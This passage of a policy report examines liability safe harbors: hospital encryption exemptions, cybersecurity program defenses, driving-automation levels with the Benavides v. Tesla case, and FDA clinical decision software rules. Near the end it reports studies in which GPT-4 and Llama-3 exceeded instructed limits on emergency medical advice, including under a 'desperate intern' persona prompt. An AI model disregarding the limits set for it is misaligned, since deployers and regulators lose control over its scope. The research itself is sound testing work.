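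The estimates also depend on few events. A rate of 1.9% comes to about 330 breaches over the four years, and only about 65 of those involved fraud. The estimated effect on fraud ranges from 0.0002 points in the simple model to 0.74 in one that compares each hospital with itself over time. That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion about fraud.

The survey also measured encryption poorly, because it recorded whether a hospital used encryption but not how much of its data it encrypted. MD Anderson, a cancer center in Texas, required staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices from 2009 and still had three incidents in 2012 and 2013 (Mondaq, 2021). A hospital with such a policy could truthfully report using encryption and still have unencrypted laptops.

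The most serious limitation is that the study counted publicized data losses rather than the harm they caused. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the files on a stolen laptop but doesn't prevent the theft, so it could prevent a great deal of identity theft without reducing the number of incidents. Miller and Tucker acknowledge that encryption very likely limits the harm from stolen data, but they argue that lost data can still do damage because people lose keys, employees who have the key can misuse it, and staff copy data onto unprotected devices. They also point out that all nine breaches whose news coverage mentioned a consumer lawsuit happened at hospitals with encryption. Nine cases are too few to show that encryption failed to limit harm, especially if large hospitals are more likely both to encrypt and to attract lawsuits.

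### Relaxed precautions and half-hearted adoption

If the increase in breaches is real, one possible explanation is that people became less careful. Staff who believe that a laptop is encrypted may take less care of it, and managers who feel protected from outsiders may pay less attention to which employees can open patient records. Miller and Tucker offer this as speculation and can't test it with their data. They compare it to the theory that drivers who wear seat belts take more risks.

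The claim about managers is plausible because encryption does not stop an employee who has legitimate access, and a law that rewards only encryption gives a company no extra reason to watch its staff. The mortgage company Countrywide advertised its encryption and access controls, yet from 2006 to 2008 an employee downloaded the records of up to two million people to sell as leads.

Another possibility is that hospitals that encrypt to satisfy a law do it badly. Miller and Tucker suggest this may explain the larger estimate in their joint model, since that estimate mainly reflects hospitals that adopted encryption because of the exemption. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, found some support for the idea in data on more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguished substantive adopters, which build technology into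 their daily routines, from symbolic adopters, which acquire it mostly to look respectable. Over time, security spending reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters. The symbolic group fits the description of compliance theater, but Angst and colleagues could not observe motives. They inferred the groups partly from how each hospital's breach risk changed over time, so the finding is not fully independent of the outcome.

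The duty to notify may have done little to prevent breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood compared states before and after they passed notification laws and found no significant change in the number of breaches or records lost between 2005 and 2019. Letting people sue over late notice made no significant difference either. They call these results precise, but the estimate for records is consistent with anything from a 70% fall to a more than fourfold increase. Even if notification laws had little effect on breaches, a company could still have bought encryption to avoid the expense of notice, without getting better at protecting data.

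The main threat has also changed since Miller and Tucker's study. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counts 6,612 large breaches that organizations reported to federal health regulators between October 2009 and December 2025. Hacking and similar incidents made up 55% of them, theft 15% and loss 3%. Encrypting a laptop's disk does little against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password. Hospitals don't have to report losing an encrypted laptop, so the small share of lost devices might mean that encryption became common, but the figures can't show whether staff became more careful.

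### Shields for a whole security program

A 2018 Ohio law sets a broader condition, giving companies an affirmative defense if they create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe Harbor Requirements* (2023), a program can qualify if it has administrative, technical and physical safeguards and reasonably conforms to a recognized industry framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The legislature wanted businesses "to achieve a higher level of cybersecurity through voluntary action", according to the act's text as quoted in Lewis Rice's *Ohio Data Protection Act Provides New Safe Harbor for Data Breaches* (2018).

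This condition covers more than encryption, so a company can't qualify by buying one product and neglecting everything else. It is also much vaguer than the encryption exemption. Nobody certifies the program in advance, so a company learns whether it qualifies only after a breach and a lawsuit, when it must prove that it followed its own program.

The Ohio defense does remove liability, but not much. The law firm Locke Lord (2021) notes that it covers only tort claims that a company failed to implement reasonable security. A company that followed a recognized framework would already have a good answer to such a claim under ordinary negligence law. The defense makes that answer more certain, which probably matters most to companies that fear an unpredictable jury. Breach victims also struggle to sue in some federal courts. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a 2012 appeals court decision that victims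 could not sue over the threat of future harm alone. Because many of these lawsuits would fail anyway, protection from them gives companies little reason to spend money on security.

Other states offer different protection. Connecticut's 2021 law shields a qualifying company only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses (Gavejian and Lazzarotti 2021). Utah requires only that a company "reasonably complies" with its program, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks could make the protection broader than Ohio's. By October 2025, six states had similar laws, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). Some AI laws also reward developers for following a risk framework.

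Congress passed a milder version for health data in December 2020, and it became law in January 2021. When federal regulators decide on fines and audits, they must consider whether an organization had recognized security practices in place for the previous 12 months. Those practices can reduce a penalty but give the organization no defense against a patient's lawsuit.

No published study appears to have measured whether the state laws that give organizations with security programs a legal defense improved security or reduced breaches. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) compares Ohio's approach with those of other states, but its survey covered organizations in Indiana and so could not test the Ohio law. Evidence on security frameworks in general is also limited. Gandal and colleagues mention research on Norwegian electricity grid operators which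 found that certification under a leading international security standard had mixed effects on technical security. Lawmakers in the states that copied Ohio therefore had little evidence that its defense worked.

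## Driver assistance and the line between supervised and self-driving cars

Cars are a closer comparison with Aguirre's proposal than encrypted files are, because a carmaker's liability depends partly on how much the car does on its own. A driver who must supervise the car usually takes most of the blame for a crash, but if the maker tells the driver to stop watching, much of the responsibility moves to the maker.

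The line between supervised and self-driving cars is a boundary in liability law, not a statutory protection. Under ordinary negligence and product liability law, a carmaker can argue that a careless driver caused the crash. But the incentive resembles that of a safe harbor, because a carmaker can lower its expected liability by keeping a person at least nominally in charge.

### From Level 2 to Level 4

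SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. Three of the levels matter here:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the car at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is driving |

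A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. It might include only divided highways in daylight.

The carmaker assigns a car's automation level based on the roles it intends for the system and the driver, so the level doesn't measure how well the car drives itself. A car that can cross a city without help is still Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to watch the road. The autonomy scales researchers have proposed for AI agents shouldn't be read as measures of skill either.

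SAE's scale divides driving tasks between the driver and the car. It doesn't assign legal liability, but lawyers use it as evidence of who should have been doing each task. A driver who reads a text message in a Level 2 car has neglected the task of supervising. Level 3 cars are intended to let drivers do this, so the maker can't blame them for inattention unless the car asked for help and they failed to respond.

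### Mercedes accepts responsibility, then withdraws the product

Mercedes-Benz brought the first Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to American drivers in late 2023, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The company had told journalists in 2022 that it, rather than the driver, would be responsible for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while the system was driving.

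That promise probably cost Mercedes less than it seems. Manufacturers were already liable for defective products. In Germany, where Drive Pilot first went on sale, a car's registered keeper is also strictly liable to crash victims and must carry insurance, whoever or whatever is driving. Mercedes further limited its exposure by restricting the system's speed, which according to Carscoops was capped at 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany and only 60 km/h (37 mph) in the United States.

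Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class, its flagship sedan. WardsAuto reports that American buyers will instead get what Mercedes calls a "Level 2++" system, while the company develops a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and a driverless Level 4 system. "Level 2++" is a marketing term, not a level on SAE's scale. With this system, the driver always remains responsible for the car, as heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* notes.

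Mercedes has therefore replaced a system for which it took more responsibility with a more capable one. The reported reasons are mostly unrelated to avoiding liability. Heise online attributes the change to weak demand, since few customers wanted a system that had a low top speed and many restrictions and could require them to take over within seconds. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs, supplier changes, and regulations that limited where the system could operate.

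Liability may still have contributed indirectly. A company that expects to pay for every crash has reason to restrict its system to easy conditions, and those restrictions made Drive Pilot unattractive. The maker of a Level 2 system can offer it on many more roads because the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes.

### Tesla keeps its customers responsible and removes its own monitors

In 2024 Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving system, which can handle most city driving but requires the driver to watch. The label made the driver's role clearer and also helped Tesla blame drivers for crashes. Tesla may have made the change to limit its liability, but it may also have been responding to California's motor vehicle department, which had accused it of false advertising in 2022 over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

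Tesla also runs a taxi service with no supervising driver. The service began in Austin in 2025 with a Tesla employee in each car as a safety monitor. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet's unsupervised distance grew from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by early September.

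In this service Tesla makes the software and operates the car, so it can't blame a customer for how the car was driven. It expanded the service anyway, less than a year after a jury ordered it to pay $243 million over an Autopilot crash. Better technology and the prospect of a profitable taxi business seem to have outweighed the extra liability, as the autonomous product's higher revenue did in the worked example above. Tesla can also choose where its taxis drive and how it maintains them, which it can't do with a customer's car.

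Tesla has moved more slowly with cars it sells than with cars it operates. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that Tesla might deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026, but that they would not yet be able to use it. The difference could be because Tesla accepts liability only where it controls the operation, but limits in the technology or in regulators' permission would explain it equally well.

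Nobody seems to have measured how liability affects these decisions the way Miller and Tucker measured the effect of the encryption exemption. The evidence is a handful of companies' choices, and in each case cost, demand, technology or regulation explains at least as much as liability.

### Whether drivers really supervise

A human supervisor makes a car safer only if they pay attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for a month as they got used to partial automation. Drivers of one of the two car models tested were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The trial had only 20 volunteers across both models, but the pattern is plausible because people have little reason to keep watching a system that rarely fails.

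In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems, including how well each one monitored the driver and responded to inattention. It rated one system, on the Lexus LS, "acceptable", two "marginal" and eleven "poor", including both Tesla systems it tested. The ratings assess design features and don't measure crashes, but they suggest that most makers were relying on drivers to supervise the systems while doing little to ensure that they did.

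The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, summarizes the agency's findings. Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its warnings did too little to keep their attention. NHTSA also considered the name misleading because it suggests the driver is not in control. Tesla's own survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

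In December 2023 Tesla responded to the investigation by recalling about two million vehicles, mostly through a software update. The update made warnings more prominent and strengthened a rule that suspends drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA soon opened a second investigation to check whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the update. Without the number of miles driven, that count can't show whether crashes became less frequent.

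The recall is better evidence for the effect of regulation than of liability. Tesla changed the monitoring after a regulator's investigation, although lawsuits over earlier crashes had been underway for years.

### The human who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that human had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

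One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at this, and the people who had designed the split of work between pilots and autopilot were not in the cockpit.

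If Elish is right, a legal rule that rewards supervision could make things worse by encouraging a company to keep a person nominally in charge, pay less when the system fails, and avoid the expense of making the system safer. Medical software raises a related concern when a busy clinician is supposed to check its advice.

One reply is that companies can make supervision effective. A camera can check whether the driver is looking at the road, the system can stay off outside the conditions it was designed for, and a driver who keeps ignoring warnings can lose access. In another study by the insurance institute, 14 drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They learned to respond quickly to its reminders, and fewer escalated to stronger warnings. But they also learned to return to other activities once they had responded. So people adapt to whatever the monitoring checks, which helps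 if it checks attention but not much if it checks only for a hand on the wheel.

Elish's argument is strongest where a person has to take over too quickly to understand what is happening. No reminder can give a driver a good view of the road two seconds after looking up. The reply to it works better for lapses that build up over minutes or weeks, because the maker can anticipate them. A Florida crash involved both problems.

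### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About a minute before he crashed, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby.

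Everyone agreed that McGee had been careless. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and that he expected the car to avoid hitting a parked vehicle.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car's records showed that McGee had been inattentive before. If a driver ignored three warnings, Autopilot turned off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, or roughly one per 100-mile commute. He could restore the system by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, and on average he had it working again in two and a half minutes. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his access.

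### Why the Level 2 label did not end the case

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the claims before trial. It argued that because Autopilot was a Level 2 system, the driver alone was responsible for deciding when to use it and for watching the road. McGee's failure to watch the road, Tesla said, was the only legal cause of the crash.

In June 2025 Bloom refused to dismiss the claims that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. Under Florida law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A driver's carelessness doesn't automatically defeat either argument, because an injury can have more than one legal cause.

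The plaintiffs' experts pointed to two main alternatives, one of which was to block Autopilot on roads outside its operational design domain. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, yet Autosteer worked on the two-lane road McGee was driving on. The experts testified that General Motors and Ford kept their systems from operating outside such limits. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order changes, had recommended this kind of restriction to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash.

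The other alternative was to suspend inattentive drivers from Autopilot for a week. Alan Moore, an engineer for the plaintiffs, argued that McGee would then either have lost Autopilot before the crash or have paid more attention to keep it. Tesla objected that Moore's supporting "study" was a series of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom agreed that this was not much of a study but let Moore testify. She added that Tesla had since adopted such a policy and would struggle to claim it had done so without considering the safety benefit.

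The evidence on causation was weaker than the evidence about the design. Both sides' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. Bloom ruled only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, since the law does not require certainty about what would have happened otherwise.

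She dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because the victims were bystanders who had never relied on Tesla's statements. Bystanders therefore had to challenge the design rather than the marketing, although the marketing could help explain why drivers trusted the design too much.

The usage records may be the most important part of the ruling for AI developers. If a developer's logs showed customers approving hundreds of an agent's actions a minute, a court could treat the logs as evidence that the developer knew nobody was reviewing the actions.

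### Who paid, and how much

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla's 33% share of that total was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

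Tesla maintains that a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026). The next table applies such a cap to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages and compares the result with other possibilities (in millions of dollars, calculated from the jury's figures).

| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total | Total as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
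| The verdict | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 | 188% |
| Punitive damages capped | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 | 132% |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 | 33% |
| Tesla liable for all the harm | 129 | 0 | 129 | 100% |

Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay for only a third of the harm even after losing in court, because McGee's role as supervisor relieves it of the other two-thirds. That is a large reduction for a company that can predict its customers' inattention. With punitive damages, the verdict exceeds the full harm in this case, but in Shavell's terms, what matters is the average over all similar crashes. Payments the size of the verdict would cover the average harm only if victims recovered that much in at least 53% of cases, or 76% with the cap.

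Victims haven't always won. In 2023, a California jury sided with Tesla against two injured passengers who had sought $400 million, in the first trial over a death allegedly caused by Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). The driver in that crash had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Since the Benavides verdict, Tesla has settled several cases. In one, a car using Full Self-Driving had killed a pedestrian in Arizona (Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In another, a car on Autopilot had hit a parked fire truck, and the settlement avoided a jury trial over Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to pay, but settlements give other carmakers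 no ruling on which designs are acceptable.

### The appeal, and a court that gave the label more weight

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A coalition of business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also objects to the punitive award, arguing that the case would create a duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

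That objection has some merit, since juries could then demand any safeguard that one competitor has tried. But industry standards are a poor guide when most of the industry does badly, as the insurance institute's ratings suggest it did. And Tesla's own manual recommended the restriction at issue.

A Florida appeals court was more sympathetic to Tesla in a similar case earlier in 2025. Jeremy Banner died when his Tesla drove under a truck trailer about ten seconds after he turned on Autopilot. According to Maderal Byrne's *Florida Court Raises Bar for Punitive Damages in Autopilot Cases* (2025), the court gave weight to Autopilot being a Level 2 system and to Tesla's repeated warnings about its limits. It found Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and blocked punitive damages, which in Florida require conduct as blameworthy as manslaughter. Banner's estate could still seek compensation.

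Bloom declined to follow that decision because she had more evidence, including evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that competitors had avoided it, and that Tesla could have avoided it too. Courts therefore don't have to take a supervision label at face value, but they need a detailed record of how the product works and what its maker knew. The verdict came more than four years after the plaintiffs filed suit, and the appeal continues.

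### A Florida bill that would have protected the label

In Florida, *SB 1616* (Leek, 2026) proposed to turn this boundary into a safe harbor by protecting makers of driving systems at Level 2 or above from most claims over design, warnings and performance. To overcome that protection, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of a known manufacturing defect in the hardware, a violation of a federal safety standard for such systems, operation outside the operational design domain, or fraud or intentional concealment of a dangerous defect.

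The exception for operation outside the design domain did not apply to Levels 1 and 2. The maker of a Level 3 system would have lost its protection if the system drove on a kind of road it was not designed for, while the maker of a Level 2 system would have kept it. The bill would therefore have removed one of the strongest arguments in Benavides. It also contained no condition on driver monitoring, so a maker could have qualified even if its system let drivers stop paying attention.

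The Florida bill would also have rewarded carmakers for calling a system Level 2 while letting it drive almost anywhere. It died in committee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) tracking page, so it provides no evidence of how carmakers would have responded.

### Britain assigns responsibility in advance

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorize a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. An authorized company, usually the maker or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. The company faces fines or the loss of its authorization if the car doesn't meet that standard, and criminal penalties if it hides important safety information.

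The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for offenses such as speeding or dangerous driving that the car commits while driving itself. But the person must still insure the car and take over when it gives a proper warning, and is responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover ends. The statute therefore protects the user and makes the company more responsible, which is nearly the reverse of Elish's crumple zone.

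Under a 2018 law, when a self-driving car injures someone, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker. Unlike Benavides Leon's family, victims don't have to prove a design defect first. The 2024 Act also makes it an offense to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when the government has not authorized it as self-driving.

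The British rules are less useful for a capable system that its maker calls driver assistance. The company needs no authorization as long as it requires drivers to watch the road, and drivers remain legally responsible however rarely they have to intervene. A maker that finds authorization expensive could do as Mercedes did in the United States and sell an advanced Level 2 system. It isn't yet clear whether many will, because the government planned to bring the full rules into force only in the second half of 2027.

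## Medical software exempt from regulation when a clinician can check its advice

A carmaker can keep a driver in charge by choosing a label, and Congress gave makers of medical software a similar choice. Under U.S. law, software that advises a doctor can escape regulation as a medical device if the doctor can check the basis for its advice. This is probably the closest existing rule to Aguirre's shield for passive systems, because it favors software that informs a person's decision over software that replaces it.

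The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which narrowed the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and must clear or approve many of them before they can be sold. Software outside the definition can be sold without FDA clearance or approval.

### Regulation and malpractice are separate

The Cures Act provision exempts the software from regulation but is not a liability safe harbor, so an injured patient can still sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor.

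Malpractice law, a form of fault-based liability, compares a doctor's care with what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation. Following bad software advice is not an automatic defense, since a competent colleague might have noticed the mistake. A doctor who rejects good advice can be liable on the same basis. The test doesn't depend on whether the FDA regulates the software.

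A patient who sues the vendor has a harder case. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and the vendor can argue that the doctor's own decision caused the injury. The exemption strengthens that argument because, to qualify, a vendor must intend doctors to rely mainly on their own judgment, and it can cite that intent in court. Tesla made a similar argument about its drivers. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would go further and give developers of tools for professionals a liability shield.

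Vendors give up little legal protection when their software is exempt. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims over a device. But most regulated medical software goes through a lighter review that usually doesn't block such claims.

### The four criteria and a sepsis alarm

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, interprets them, they are roughly these:

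1. The software does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. The vendor intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

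A hospital tool might read patients' records and sound an alarm when someone seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool can meet the first two criteria if it uses lab results and vital signs that nurses record at occasional checks. It fails them if it analyzes hourly oxygen and heart rate readings, because the FDA considers those readings a pattern.

The alarm is a device either way. It fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnosis, and criterion 4 because the staff have too little time to review the basis for that diagnosis before they act.

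The vendor could escape regulation by replacing the alarm with a list of possible explanations for a stable patient's symptoms, shown to a doctor with the evidence for each. This version leaves more to the doctor, but it might save fewer people from sepsis, since an alarm is most useful when nobody is looking at the patient's chart.

After notice and a comment period, the law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

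### A language model that suggests diagnoses

Suppose a doctor types a patient's symptoms and test results into a language model and asks for likely diagnoses. This text generally satisfies the first two criteria, though a photo of a rash would not. A ranked list of possible diagnoses can satisfy the third. If a patient asks the same question, the software fails the third criterion because the exemption doesn't cover advice to patients or caregivers.

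Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model to meet. At a March 2026 briefing, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models fail this test. A doctor can't inspect the computation that produced a diagnosis, and any explanation the model writes afterward is more generated text, which can be fluent but wrong. The model may also invent a citation or cite a real study that doesn't support the claim.

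The first objection seems to rest on a stricter standard than the statute's. A doctor can check a colleague's diagnosis against the chart and a textbook without knowing what happened in the colleague's brain, and can check a model's diagnosis the same way. The objection about citations is more serious, because few doctors have time to look up every source.

### How the FDA loosened its reading

The four criteria haven't changed since 2016, but the FDA's interpretation has. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reports that the agency's 2022 guidance was significantly narrower than its 2019 draft, so some software that had seemed exempt no longer qualified. Critics thought some of the new conditions had no basis in the statute and discouraged innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

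The FDA issued a looser version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. It did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The main differences are:

| Feature | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
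| A risk score for a disease | Device | The same leniency in some cases, such as future heart disease, but not for a heart emergency in the next 24 hours |
| Advice for an urgent decision | Device | Still a device, mainly because the professional has no time to review the advice |
| Explanation of how the software works | Detailed | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

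The FDA is lenient toward single recommendations and risk scores only as a policy of not enforcing the rules, which it can withdraw. A vendor that designs a product around this policy therefore takes a risk that a vendor with a true exemption does not.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, was a reason the FDA treated single recommendations more strictly than lists in 2022. In its guidance that year, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) transcribes, the FDA said that a professional would be more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than one from a list. The 2026 version still discusses automation bias but omits that claim.

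### What vendors did at the boundary

There is little evidence of how vendors responded. Nobody appears to have counted the features that companies added or removed to stay exempt. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers' accounts and from the incentives in the rules.

The 2022 guidance gave vendors a reason to offer several options even when one was clearly best. A tool that recommended a single antibiotic counted as a device, while a tool that ranked three might be exempt.

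Gonzalez and Newberger write that the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed virtually impossible to meet, and that vendors struggled to explain their software sufficiently without revealing proprietary information. These vendors could reveal more, use a simpler algorithm, seek clearance, or sell the product anyway and hope the FDA didn't object.

Something like the last choice seems to have happened with fitness trackers, which fall under a separate FDA policy. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, large companies sold unregulated heart rate monitors for years, while smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products and learned that theirs counted as medical devices. An unclear boundary can therefore put companies at a disadvantage for trying to respect it.

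Developers of general chatbots mostly avoid regulation without having to meet the four criteria. A device is, by definition, something its maker intends for a medical purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, explain that the FDA does not regulate most language models because they carry disclaimers that they are not for medical advice.

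That position is harder to defend for a chatbot that a company sells to answer health questions. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device, because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care.

### Whether stated limits hold

Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a general model within the regulatory exemption. They told 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act as unregulated tools in a doctor's office, supporting a professional's judgment and avoiding specific diagnoses or directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked for advice on preventive care and on an emergency in each of five medical settings. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 emergency answers per model.

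Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the limits. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific advice that would make the software a device. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change these overall rates. The researchers also posed as a desperate intern to get device-like advice, but in most cases the models had already given it without that prompt.

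Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but following them could be worse for the patient. For an opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. That is good advice even for a bystander. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, although their published sample includes Llama-3 suggesting aspirin, which does not treat an opioid overdose. A rule against specific emergency advice would block the advice to give naloxone as well as the advice to give aspirin.

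The exemption also depends on who is asking, which a general model cannot reliably determine. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) presented 41 models with 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models answered clinicians as a consulting colleague would and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. But anyone can write like a clinician, so a developer that wanted to serve only professionals would have to verify its users.

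Medical disclaimers in AI answers may be disappearing. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models from several years. The share of answers with an explicit medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, and the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. In contrast, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of newer models' answers to text questions about low back pain, but in only 28% of answers to questions with images. Differences in the questions and in what counted as a disclaimer may explain much of the gap between the two studies.

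It isn't clear that these disclaimers protect patients. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites earlier work suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect on users, but it also cites a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Criterion 4 is useful only if professionals who can check the advice notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

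| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, although they could have checked it against the mammogram. Software that reads mammograms fails criterion 1, so it is a device whether or not a clinician can check its advice, but there is little reason to think doctors review text-based advice more carefully.

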